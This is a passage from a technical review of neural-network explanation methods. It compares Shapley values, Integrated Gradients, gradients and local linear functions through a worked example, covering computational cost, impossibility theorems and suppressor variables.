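These values match those from Integrated Gradients, but not the Shapley values. Rescale and Integrated Gradients always agree in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. In such a network, each hidden unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline to the input, so the unit's average slope along that line equals its Rescale slope. The two methods can differ in deeper networks.

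Chen and colleagues explain that the Rescale rule approximates Shapley values by computing them exactly for each nonlinear unit on its own, then passing them back as if the rest of the calculation were linear. The resulting attributions are correct in a fully linear model. In other networks, they still add up to the change in output, but the division between features can be wrong.

A more elaborate version, the RevealCancel rule, separates the inputs that raise a unit's weighted sum from those that lower it, and computes Shapley values for the two groups. In the running example, x1 raises the second unit's sum by 2 and x2 lowers it by 1. Treating them as two players gives x1 an attribution of 1.5 and x2 an attribution of −0.5 for that unit. Combined with the first unit, the attributions are 7/6 and 11/6, which are closer to the Shapley values.

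| Method, baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Deep SHAP, Rescale rule | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Deep SHAP, RevealCancel rule | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| Shapley values | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The original Deep SHAP used the average input as its baseline. Chen and colleagues instead averaged over many baselines, in line with their theorem. For small photographs, using 1,000 random baselines gave credit to dark areas that a single black baseline had missed. With a fixed set of baselines, Deep SHAP has no random step, so it returns the same answer every time, even when that answer is not the Shapley value.

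### The cost of exact values

With n features there are 2^n sets, or about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Each set requires one run of the network, or one run per background record for marginal values.

Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline and marginal values can be computed efficiently for linear models and decision trees. For neural networks, even baseline values, the simplest kind, are hard to compute in general, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast for every network. How features are removed also matters, because conditional values can be hard to compute even for a decision tree.

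Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied what makes exact Shapley values hard to compute for binarized networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or +1. Limiting the number of layers does not make the problem easy, but limiting their width allows a polynomial-time algorithm. If the network also meets a sparsity condition, exact values can be computed efficiently even for arbitrarily large networks. It would be useful to know whether width is also the main obstacle in ordinary ReLU networks.

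#### Exact values without trying every set

These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes advantage of this. It starts with all the sets in one group and calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output across the group. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the group into sets with a certain feature and sets without it, then repeats the calculation. The bounds on the outputs give bounds on the Shapley values, which tighten with each split.

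If the network applies the same linear rule to all the mixtures in a group, a feature contributes the same amount to each of them, so the algorithm does not have to examine them separately. For a fully linear model, the algorithm finishes in the first step. The regions that make exact linear rules possible can therefore also reduce the computation needed for exact Shapley values.

On networks for tabular data, the standard program for computing exact Shapley values ran out of memory above 20 features. The new algorithm computed exact values for up to 25 features, taking about five minutes with 25. For a network with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to determine each value to within 10 per cent of the network's output, but could not reach 1 per cent within ten minutes. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not find useful bounds.

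The number of features doesn't reliably predict the running time. Boetius and colleagues explained a digit classifier's output after dividing the image into 64 blocks. There are more than 10^19 sets of blocks, but the algorithm found exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the output was constant across many of them. The running time also depends on the activation function. For networks trained on the same mushroom data, computing exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU and 670 seconds with tanh, which has no straight segments.

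#### Sampling error

Estimates from a small sample of orders can be far from the true value. In the running example, one random order gives x1 an attribution of either 0 or 3, with equal probability. With 100 random orders, about 95 per cent of estimates would lie between 1.2 and 1.8, and with 10,000, between 1.47 and 1.53. The attributions for each order add up to 3, so the total is always correct and checking it does not detect the error. The same is true of Kernel SHAP, which imposes the correct total as a constraint.

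Repeating a Kernel SHAP calculation reveals its error. Boetius and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 100 times at each sample size on three datasets, up to the largest sample that fitted in memory, and it never became as accurate as their own method. One run is much faster than an exact calculation but doesn't show how large its error is. On the mushroom data, 100 runs at the largest sample size took 346 seconds, far longer than the exact calculation. Sampling is still the practical choice for most large networks, if the user repeats it often enough to check the differences that matter.

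### When baseline Shapley values match Integrated Gradients

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, studied the choice between the two methods at the bank Wells Fargo. They prove that the methods agree for additive functions, which are sums of one-feature functions, however curved those are. They also agree for simple products such as x1·x2·x3, and for sums of such products. But they can disagree when an interaction is more complicated:

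| Function, with baseline (0, 0) | Input | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x1·x2² | (1, 1) | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| max(x1, x2) | (4, 2) | 4, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Running example | (2, 1) | 2/3, 7/3 | 3/2, 3/2 |

For the maximum of x1 and x2, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1 because x1 is larger along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values give x2 some credit because x2 would raise the output if x1 were still 0. ReLU networks can easily compute maxima, so this kind of disagreement is likely in practice.

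Feng and colleagues measured the difference between the two methods' attributions at 100 random inputs, using ReLU networks trained on artificial data. Each training set had 10,000 records with independent inputs between −1 and 2, and the baseline was the midpoint, 0.5. The first network learned an additive function of five inputs. The two methods give identical attributions for the true function, but their attributions for the network differed slightly because it had not learned an exactly additive function. The second network learned a function of eight inputs that included a product, a maximum and an absolute value. The methods disagreed more on this network than on the first, but not much more than they did on the true function.

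They conclude that the differences are "not excessively big", and recommend baseline Shapley values because they also work for tree-based models. The evidence for this is limited, because they present the differences only as histograms, without comparing them with the size of the attributions or checking whether the ranking of features changed. In the running example, the methods differ by 5/6 for each feature when the total is 3. The recommendation also suits tables with few columns better than images, for which exact Shapley values would usually take too long to compute.

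### From single predictions to a whole dataset

#### Average size

The simplest way to summarise attributions is to average them over the dataset. Marzouk and colleagues use the plain average as one definition of a global Shapley value when they compare the variants. This average can hide every feature's effect. If the background for marginal Shapley values is the dataset itself, the features' averages add up to zero, and in a linear model each average is zero because the feature's deviations above and below its mean cancel out.

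The usual remedy is to average the absolute values. For the four points of the running example, used as both inputs and background, this average is 0.75 for both features. The average measures how much each feature typically moves the prediction, but not in which direction. It also combines the strength of a feature's effect with the spread of its values. In the global linear function, the coefficient of x2 is twice that of x1, but x1 varies over twice the range, so the two features look equally important. These averages can't be used to reconstruct the network's outputs, so they have no R² or other measure of fidelity.

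#### Averaged curves

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues tested summaries that keep more of the information. For example, the value of their gSHAP curve for temperature at 10 degrees is the average Shapley value of temperature over all training records with that temperature. A gGRAD curve averages gradient times input in the same way. The sum of the curves for all features is an additive function that can be used to predict the network's outputs.

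For the four points of the running example, the gSHAP curve for x1 rises from −0.75 at 0 to 0.75 at 2, and the curve for x2 rises by the same amount between 0 and 1. Their slopes, 0.75 and 1.5, are the coefficients of the global linear function. When the inputs are independent, the marginal values are exact and the same data are used as background, averaging always produces the best additive fit, so it does as well as fitting the curves directly.

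Real inputs are usually correlated, which can make the averaged curves worse. Tan and colleagues compared them with additive functions fitted to the network's outputs, using either decision trees or splines, which are smooth curves. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives the root-mean-square difference from the network's outputs, so lower is better. The units vary between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

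| Dataset | Fitted splines | gSHAP | gGRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Loan risk scores | 1.71 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Magic | 1.75 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| FICO credit data | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The fitted functions should have less of this error, since fitting minimises it. But the gap for the loan scores is too large to ignore, and correlated inputs may not be the only cause. If a feature takes a different value in almost every record, there are few attributions to average at each value, so the curve keeps their noise.

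Averaging also makes the explanations less accurate. For bicycle rentals, the sum of a record's SHAP values predicted the actual number of rentals with an error of 0.37, compared with 1.02 for the gSHAP curves. For loans, the errors were 1.99 and 5.10. The individual values did about as well as the network because they add up to its output, but computing them requires running the network on each new record. The curves need no further runs, but like any additive function they cannot represent interactions. For example, if a network outputs x1·x2 and the inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, both curves are flat.

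gGRAD has an additional problem, which begins before the averaging. Tan and colleagues add gradient times input to the network's output at zero, so, as with Viaña's contributions, the total need not match the network's output. On the Magic data, gGRAD failed badly for a smaller network with 8 hidden units, with an error of 35.40 compared with 1.11 for the splines. About 99 per cent of the gradients were between −5.6 and 6, but 16 of them were above 1,000 or below −1,000. A very steep slope in a narrow region may hardly affect the network's output, but multiplying it by the whole input value extends it all the way to zero.

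#### Groups of similar explanations

Averages can also hide differences between groups of records. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) describes Global Attribution Mapping, which groups the attributions before summarising them. The method takes the absolute values of each record's attributions and converts them to percentages of their total. It then measures how much the ranking of features by attribution differs between records, giving more weight to important features. A clustering algorithm uses these differences to form groups, and the most central record in each group serves as its summary. The user chooses the number of groups, and the method reports how many records each contains.

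Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which feature A determined the class for half of the records and feature B for the other half. Using attributions from LIME, the method found groups of 953 and 1,047 records. The summary for the first group assigned 93 per cent of the importance to A, and the summary for the second assigned 95 per cent to B. When A determined the class for three-quarters of the records, its group contained 72 per cent of the records. On mushroom data, with attributions from DeepLIFT, the method produced three groups, but on average eight of the ten most important features were the same in all three, so grouping the records added less information.

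Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. Attributions of 3 and −1 for one borrower and −3 and 1 for another both become 75 and 25 per cent, so the method would group the two borrowers together even though each feature affects them in opposite directions. The summaries also contain no coefficients or intercepts, so they cannot predict how an output would change. Merging regional rules, as Aletheia does, keeps the signs and gives each group a function that can make predictions. A single fitted linear function also keeps the signs, but in the artificial data it would have to give some weight to both A and B for every record, although only one of them matters for any given record.

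## Accuracy and consistency compared

Coefficients and attributions can disagree and still all be correct, because they describe different changes in the input. In the running example, raising x2 by 0.1 from the input (2, 1) raises the output by 0.3, as the coefficient of 3 predicts. Integrated Gradients gives x2 an attribution of 7/3, and baseline Shapley values give it 1.5, but both describe the change from the baseline (0, 0) to the input.

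The table compares the network's response to four changes with the response predicted from each explanation. In the first row, the predictions from attributions assume that the credit for x2 grew at a steady rate as x2 rose from 0 to 1.

| Change from (2, 1) | Network | Local linear function | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x2 by 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.23 | +0.15 |
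| Set x1 to 0 | −3 | −2 | −0.67 | −1.5 |
| Set x2 to 0 | −3 | −3 | −2.33 | −1.5 |
| Set both to 0 | −3 | −5 | −3 | −3 |

The local linear function is right for both changes to x2 because (2, 1.1) and (2, 0) lie in the same region as (2, 1). It is wrong for the other two changes, which leave the region. The attributions are right only when both features return to the baseline, the one case that completeness guarantees. The Shapley value of 1.5 for x1 is the average of 3 and 0, but removing x1 never changes the output by 1.5.

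### Front-propagation's claims

Viaña criticises perturbation-based methods for producing results that vary between runs, using linear functions that only approximate the network's reasoning, and having to run the network many times. He does not list the methods he means, but he describes Integrated Gradients as systematically perturbing the input, so readers may assume the criticism covers it.

LIME and Shapley values estimated by sampling can give different attributions each time they are run on the same input, so the first criticism of them is fair. Exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and number of steps give the same attributions every time.

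To support the second criticism, Viaña points out that his linear function equals the network's output at the base input, and writes that this does not happen with perturbation-based methods. LIME's function may indeed not match that output. But Kernel SHAP's function does, and exact Integrated Gradients attributions plus the baseline output sum to it, so matching the output is common among the alternatives. Front-propagation also matches the network's slope, as does any program that computes the gradient.

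Front-propagation takes less computation than Integrated Gradients and Shapley values on small networks, as does the gradient. The remaining difference in the abstract's comparison is that front-propagation returns a linear function of the inputs, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not. This makes it the better choice for predicting the effect of a small enough change in the inputs.

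### Crossing a border between regions

A repeatable method can still explain neighbouring inputs inconsistently. The inputs (2, 1.9) and (2, 2.1) lie on either side of the border where the second hidden unit switches off. The network outputs 5.7 at the first and 6.2 at the second. The table gives the explanations for x1 and x2, with (0, 0) as the baseline. It also gives the cosine similarity, which Chu and colleagues use to measure neighbour consistency.

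| Explanation | At (2, 1.9) | At (2, 2.1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 0.89 |
| Baseline Shapley values | 1.95, 3.75 | 2.00, 4.20 | 0.999 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97, 4.73 | 3.02, 3.18 | 0.85 |

The coefficients change by the same amount however close the two inputs are to the border. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure consistency by the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, and this ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. Baseline Shapley values cannot jump like this in a ReLU network because they combine the network's outputs at a few mixed inputs, and those outputs vary continuously.

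The Integrated Gradients attributions change even more than the coefficients here because the baseline, (0, 0), lies on the same border. The line from the baseline to (2, 1.9) runs entirely on one side of the border, and the line to (2, 2.1) runs entirely on the other. With (2, 0) as the baseline, the attributions go from 0 and 5.7 to 0 and 6.2, without a jump. How consistent Integrated Gradients is between neighbouring inputs therefore depends partly on the baseline.

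The jump in the coefficients is accurate. Each unit increase in x2 adds 3 to the output below the border and 2 above it, and someone deciding how far to raise x2 needs to know this. Shapley values vary more smoothly, but they do not show the change in slope.

### One explanation for every input

*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a much stricter definition of consistency, under which a method must return the same function for every input. In the paper's example, a system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1 unit to signal A, 1 to B and 2 to C. A doctor might expect a recommendation of 2 units for a patient without C, but a nonlinear network could recommend 3, with 1.5 units now attributed to each of A and B.

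It has been proved that no method can always be interpretable, consistent in this sense and exact at every input. For linear explanations, this follows because a single linear function can't match a nonlinear network everywhere. The local linear function and Shapley values are not consistent, and the global linear function is not exact at every input.

The theorem concerns explanations that remove features, so the "inputs" are all the versions of one record with some features missing. Zhang and colleagues fit a single function to these versions by regression, with a penalty that favours small coefficients. In the running example, the fit without the penalty is the global linear function from the four corner points, which is off by 0.75 at each of them. The Kernel SHAP function is off by 1.5 when only one feature is present, and its average squared error is twice as large.

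Zhang and colleagues report errors up to 31.8 times lower than those of other methods on film reviews and photographs. Their method should do well here because it minimises this error and its functions can include products of features as well as single features. The result is still useful to anyone who wants to predict what would happen without several of the features, since Shapley values are not designed for that.

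### The same fit in different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the network. The methods include LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They differ in where they sample the network and which error they minimise.

LIME and Kernel SHAP remove features from the input and minimise the squared difference between the outputs of a linear model and those of the network. The gradient methods minimise the squared difference between their slopes, so the best fit is the network's average slope over the sampled points. If those points are the input plus Gaussian noise, the average is SmoothGrad, which was designed to reduce noise in gradients. As the noise shrinks, SmoothGrad becomes the gradient. If the points are random fractions of the input,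 multiplying the average slope by the input gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

C-LIME, a variant of LIME, also adds Gaussian noise to the input, but fits the outputs instead of the slopes. Han and colleagues cite an earlier proof that C-LIME's coefficients equal SmoothGrad's in expectation. This follows from Stein's lemma, because the noisy inputs are normally distributed.

#### No free lunch

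Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Every linear function has a largest error over all inputs, and d is the smallest value that error can take. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This is because the explanation is itself a linear function, so its error is at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

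For a single ReLU unit with inputs between −2 and 2, d is 0.5. The local linear function at an input of 1 is x, which matches the unit exactly for all positive inputs but is off by 2 at −2. The theorem shows that no linear explanation is best everywhere, but it does not rank the methods. The second neighbourhood may also consist of inputs that never occur in practice.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by whether its explanation recovers the network when the network is itself linear. With continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the network's coefficients. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME and Kernel SHAP fail the test because they return each coefficient times its input value. For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend the first three methods, or versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that omit the final multiplication.

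This is good advice for someone who wants coefficients. But the test rejects methods for returning coefficient times input, which is the correct attribution in a linear model with a zero baseline. A stronger objection to removing features is that it uses only two values of each feature. If a network computes sin(πx), its output is 0 at both x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so the Shapley value is 0, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

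#### The choice of test decides the winner

Han and colleagues also compared the methods on 100 test records from each of two datasets, one on life expectancy and one on home equity loans. They changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. If the ranking is good, the prediction should move little.

When they replaced these features with zero, the best methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The pattern held across datasets and models, and also when they changed the most important features. Tests that remove features therefore favour attributions, while tests that alter them slightly favour coefficients. Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME by setting pixels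 to zero, which makes OpenBox's better result more notable.

### Why attributions leave something out

A linear function of n inputs has n coefficients and an intercept, but an attribution method returns only n numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, build an impossibility result on this difference. They consider two properties that a set of scores might have in a piecewise linear network:

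- Weak dependence: all inputs in a region get the same scores, which depend only on that region's rule.
- Completeness, in a broader sense than usual: the network's output, or its difference from the baseline output, can be worked out from the scores and the inputs.

They prove that no method can satisfy both in general. Under weak dependence, a method has to summarise n + 1 numbers in n scores, so some different rules must get the same scores. For instance, x1 + 3·x2 − 2 and x1 + 3·x2 have the same coefficients, but their outputs differ by 2. The proof also needs an assumption, such as that the scores vary continuously with the rule, because otherwise a method could encode two real numbers in one by interleaving their digits. Any readable explanation would meet this assumption.

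The exceptions are networks without biases, linear models, and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same region. In all of these, the intercepts are zero or cancel out.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 2.5 to x1 and 3.5 to x2 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 to x1 and 6 to x2 at (4, 4). The top-ranked feature changes, although the function is 3·x1 + x2 at both points and x1 has three times the effect of x2.

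A ReLU network cannot compute that function exactly because the function's output jumps, but the running example behaves similarly. The rule is x1 + 3·x2 − 2 at both (2, 1) and (6, 1). Integrated Gradients attributes 0.67 to x1 and 2.33 to x2 at the first point, and 4.29 and 2.71 at the second, so the ranking changes. This change is reasonable if the question is how the output built up from the baseline, since x1 rose by 6 to reach the second point. It would mislead someone who wanted to know which variable to change next.

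#### Giving credit to the biases

The local linear function avoids the conflict by keeping the intercept. Srinivas and Fleuret go further and divide the intercept among the network's biases. They prove that the output of a ReLU network equals

(gradient for the inputs) · (inputs) + (gradient for the biases) · (biases)

At (2, 1) in the running example, the first term is 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. The only bias is the −1 in the first hidden unit, and the derivative of the output with respect to it is 2, so the second term is 2·(−1) = −2. The total is 3. Unlike front-propagation, this "full gradient" shows which hidden unit the constant comes from.

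Srinivas and Fleuret replace each smooth activation function with its tangent line and treat the line's intercept as an extra bias. Viaña uses the same tangent lines five years later.

The full gradient also accounts for the output where the slope is zero. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient times input attributes none of the output to x, while the full gradient attributes the output of 1 to the constant at the front of the formula. This correctly describes the calculation at x = 2, but it does not show that the output would be 0 if x were 0.

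Srinivas and Fleuret tested several methods on handwritten digits. In one test, they removed pixels to turn an 8 into a 3 and measured the change in the log-odds. The gradient scored 11.9, Integrated Gradients 10.8 and a map based on the full gradient 12.9, but these differences are small relative to the standard deviations of about 18 to 20. In another test, they blackened the half of the pixels that each method ranked as least important. The output changed by an average of 29 per cent with the gradient's ranking and 0 per cent with that of Integrated Gradients.

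They suggest that Integrated Gradients suits images with only black and white pixels. The method may have a more direct advantage. With a black baseline, it gives black pixels no attribution, so they rank last by attribution size, and blackening them has no effect. Because most pixels in these images are black, the perfect score may reveal little about how the network uses the digit itself.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

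*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from an attribution if the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The paper measures success by adding the share of rising cases the user identifies correctly to the share of falling cases identified correctly, so tossing a coin gives a total of 1. It proves that for any complete and linear attribution method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the total guaranteed across all the networks considered is at most 1. "Linear" here means that if the network is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

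The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3·x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) show why. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 for both. Yet at x = 1, f is rising and g is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can build such pairs for any behaviour near the input and any attribution.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, so that the function can change between the two. Second, the set of possible networks must include the constructed examples, which are piecewise linear outside the neighbourhood. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the network is linear.

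Trained networks may not resemble the constructed ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the functions a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these functions. Their stated condition restricts only the baseline's average value of xⁿ, which is not enough to guarantee this. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2 per cent of the functions. The result holds if the baseline inputs average zero.

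#### Tests on eight datasets

The comparison used ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets, with explanations of 20 test examples per network. The two tasks were to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The correct answers came from moving each feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and running the network at 20 points.

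SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These results from trained networks are the most direct evidence that coefficients are better than attributions for predicting the effect of moderate changes.

For the first task, however, part of the failure comes from the test's assumption that a positive attribution means raising the feature raises the output. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative attribution if its value is below the baseline. This happens for many features when the baseline is the average record, but never when it is each feature's minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the minimum generally worked better.

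Dividing each attribution by the feature's change from the baseline would correct the sign in a linear model, and it would be easy to rerun the test that way. The theorem would still apply, because it covers every way of reading the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their reading because practitioners use it, so the results are still a warning about current practice.

Their remedy is to run the network at many nearby inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and the user wants to detect a 1 per cent change in output within a 5 per cent change in the feature. Their formula gives a success rate of 92 per cent after five runs for one feature, but they estimate that ten features together would need about 20,000 runs. If the user has the weights of a ReLU network, ExactLine is better for one feature because it finds every linear piece along the line.

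### How much a slope reveals

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. How small the changes must be depends on the network. A hidden unit might switch on just beyond any distance the user chose in advance.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about this weakness in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions that the user considers possible and keep those that match the network's prediction at one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one. Their measure, Rademacher complexity, is based on how well the functions in a set can match random labels.

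The prediction and the gradient at an input fully determine a linear function, so the gradient is very informative when the user knows the function is linear. It is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, because changing such a function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input can give it a new slope there without affecting its outputs at the other inputs in a sample. The gradient is also uninformative for functions that stay close to a straight line but may have small, steep ripples. Günther and colleagues report similar results for piecewise linear functions, and prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

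They conclude that current local explanations of complex models are "meaningless" unless the developer adds information about the model. This goes further than the theorem, because the gradient still gives the correct slope at the input, even if it gives no information about the function elsewhere. But someone who wants to challenge a refused loan usually needs to know about other inputs, such as the same application with a higher income.

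Günther and colleagues show two ways to make gradients informative. The developer can guarantee limits on the network's slopes and curvature, or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. A regional rule with its inequalities provides the second guarantee, but front-propagation doesn't, since it returns the rule without the inequalities. Even with the inequalities, the guarantee may cover very little, because many regions in trained networks contain only one record.

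### Disagreement on real tasks

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and others called the disagreement problem. They also found that practitioners tend to choose between methods by ad hoc rules such as personal preference. Han and colleagues cite both findings. Much of the conflict is expected if the methods measure different things, as a coefficient and an attribution do.

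*SoK* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023), a review with new experiments, compared nine methods on three security tasks: finding anomalies in system logs, predicting malware and detecting images altered to fool a classifier. The methods differed widely in the relevance they gave to features. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. But the gradient revealed differences between normal and altered images that Integrated Gradients did not, so the methods' ranking depended on the task. Security experts who reviewed the explanations found them hard to use.

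In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) separate two goals that such comparisons often mix. They trained convolutional networks to recognise from brain scans what people were doing or feeling. The three datasets covered 44 people moving their hands, feet or tongue, 44 people doing a memory task, and 58 people experiencing pain or thinking about a break-up.

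Thomas and colleagues first tested whether each method identified the brain regions that the network needed to make correct predictions. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and similar methods did best, and the researchers recommend them for understanding the network. The researchers then compared the explanations with a standard linear analysis of the same scans and with a meta-analysis of 13,459 publications. The gradient and related methods matched both analyses more closely, and the researchers recommend them for studying the brain.

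The first recommendation depends on what one wants to understand about the network. Tests of which regions the network needs measure the effect of removing them, and Han and colleagues found that such tests favour attributions. In brain scans, the effect of slightly raising the activity at a single point may also be of little interest.

None of these three studies tested front-propagation or OpenBox, but they did test the gradient, whose values are the coefficients of the local linear function if both use the same output (scores or probabilities). The more direct comparisons are of OpenBox with LIME, Re3 with LIME and SHAP, and OpenAPI with Integrated Gradients. These comparisons cover repeatability, neighbour consistency, rankings and the effect of removing pixels, but not the accuracy of predictions about moderate changes, which Bilodeau and colleagues measured.

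### Agreement after retraining

Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, are almost identical in the training data. One network might learn 2·x1 and another 2·x2, with nearly the same predictions. The coefficients are (2, 0) for the first network and (0, 2) for the second. Because both networks are linear, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values also shift from x1 to x2, so switching to either method doesn't make the explanations more consistent.

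*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this problem. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof requires only that equally good models can rank the features differently, because no single ranking can then be faithful to all of those models. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the proof, so an error in the logic is unlikely. This does not establish how often trained networks meet the condition.

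One solution is to average the coefficients over many networks. In the example, this gives each input a coefficient of 1, which is stable but describes neither network. Another is to report the two inputs as tied.

When retrained networks compute nearly the same function, the methods can differ in stability. If two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, their baseline Shapley values for the same input and baseline can't differ by more than 0.02, because each value is an average of differences between two outputs. Their slopes can differ by any amount, because a tiny ripple in the output can be very steep. Their Integrated Gradients attributions can also differ by any amount. This favors Shapley values when stability matters more than knowing the effect of a small change.

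In practice, the advantage may be smaller. Shapley values also use the network's outputs for unrealistic mixtures of features, where retrained networks can differ widely even if they agree on real records. Bilodeau and colleagues explained the same 20 examples with all ten networks for each dataset. A similar experiment could test this by measuring how much each method's results vary between networks.

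## When correct coefficients mislead about the data

Even if a network is exactly linear and a method recovers its coefficients without error, those coefficients can give a false picture of the data. Suppose one sensor records a signal s mixed with a disturbance d, and another sensor records only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d
x2 = d

The rule x1 − x2 predicts the target, s, perfectly because subtracting x2 removes the disturbance. So x2 has a coefficient of −1, although it is independent of the target. An input like this, which improves predictions only by cancelling noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable.

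*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model adjusts for age by giving it a nonzero coefficient. A doctor who concluded from that coefficient that the disease is related to age would be wrong.

A suppressor can even have the largest coefficient. If the second sensor recorded half the disturbance, the perfect rule would be x1 − 2·x2.

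The coefficient of −1 still describes the function correctly, since raising x2 by 1 in a record without changing x1 lowers the output by 1. But when the disturbance rises by 1, both sensors register the increase, so the output stays the same.

### Turning coefficients into patterns

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a correction that Haufe and others proposed in 2014. It converts the coefficients w of a linear model into a "pattern". For a model with one output, the formula is

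pattern = Cov(x) · w / (variance of the output)

If s and d each have variance 1, then x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the coefficients (1, −1) gives 2·1 − 1·1 = 1 for x1 and 1·1 − 1·1 = 0 for x2. Dividing by the variance of the output s, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0), where the 0 belongs to the suppressor x2.

Each entry in the pattern is the slope of a regression that predicts one input from the output. In the example, when the output is higher by 1, on average x1 is higher by 1 and x2 is no different.

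For a global linear function fitted by least squares, multiplying the coefficients by Cov(x) gives the covariance of each input with the network's output. One can therefore find the pattern, up to scale, without fitting the function. Patterns can also change less than coefficients when a network is retrained. For example, if x1 and x2 are nearly identical, a network that computes 2·x1 and one that computes 2·x2 both have a pattern of about (0.5, 0.5).

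A pattern can't replace the coefficients in making predictions. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, the model outputs 1, but using the pattern (1, 0) as coefficients would give 3. The correction is complete only if the model removes the whole disturbance. A model that uses x1 alone has the pattern (1, 0.5), which gives x2 a nonzero value because the output still contains the disturbance.

### Attributions on the same model

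Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values give the same attributions on linear models. With a signal of 1, a disturbance of 2 and a baseline of zero, both give 3 to x1 and −2 to the suppressor, x2. The suppressor's attribution is twice the size of the output, which is 1.

A baseline of (2, 2), which has the same disturbance but no signal, would give 1 and 0. However, only someone who knew that x2 is a suppressor would have a reason to choose it.

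Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many methods on a similar two-input classifier. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor. The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct formula also assigns importance to the suppressor unless x2 equals its baseline value. The suppressor also appears important in tests that remove or shuffle a feature, so these tests can't reveal the problem.

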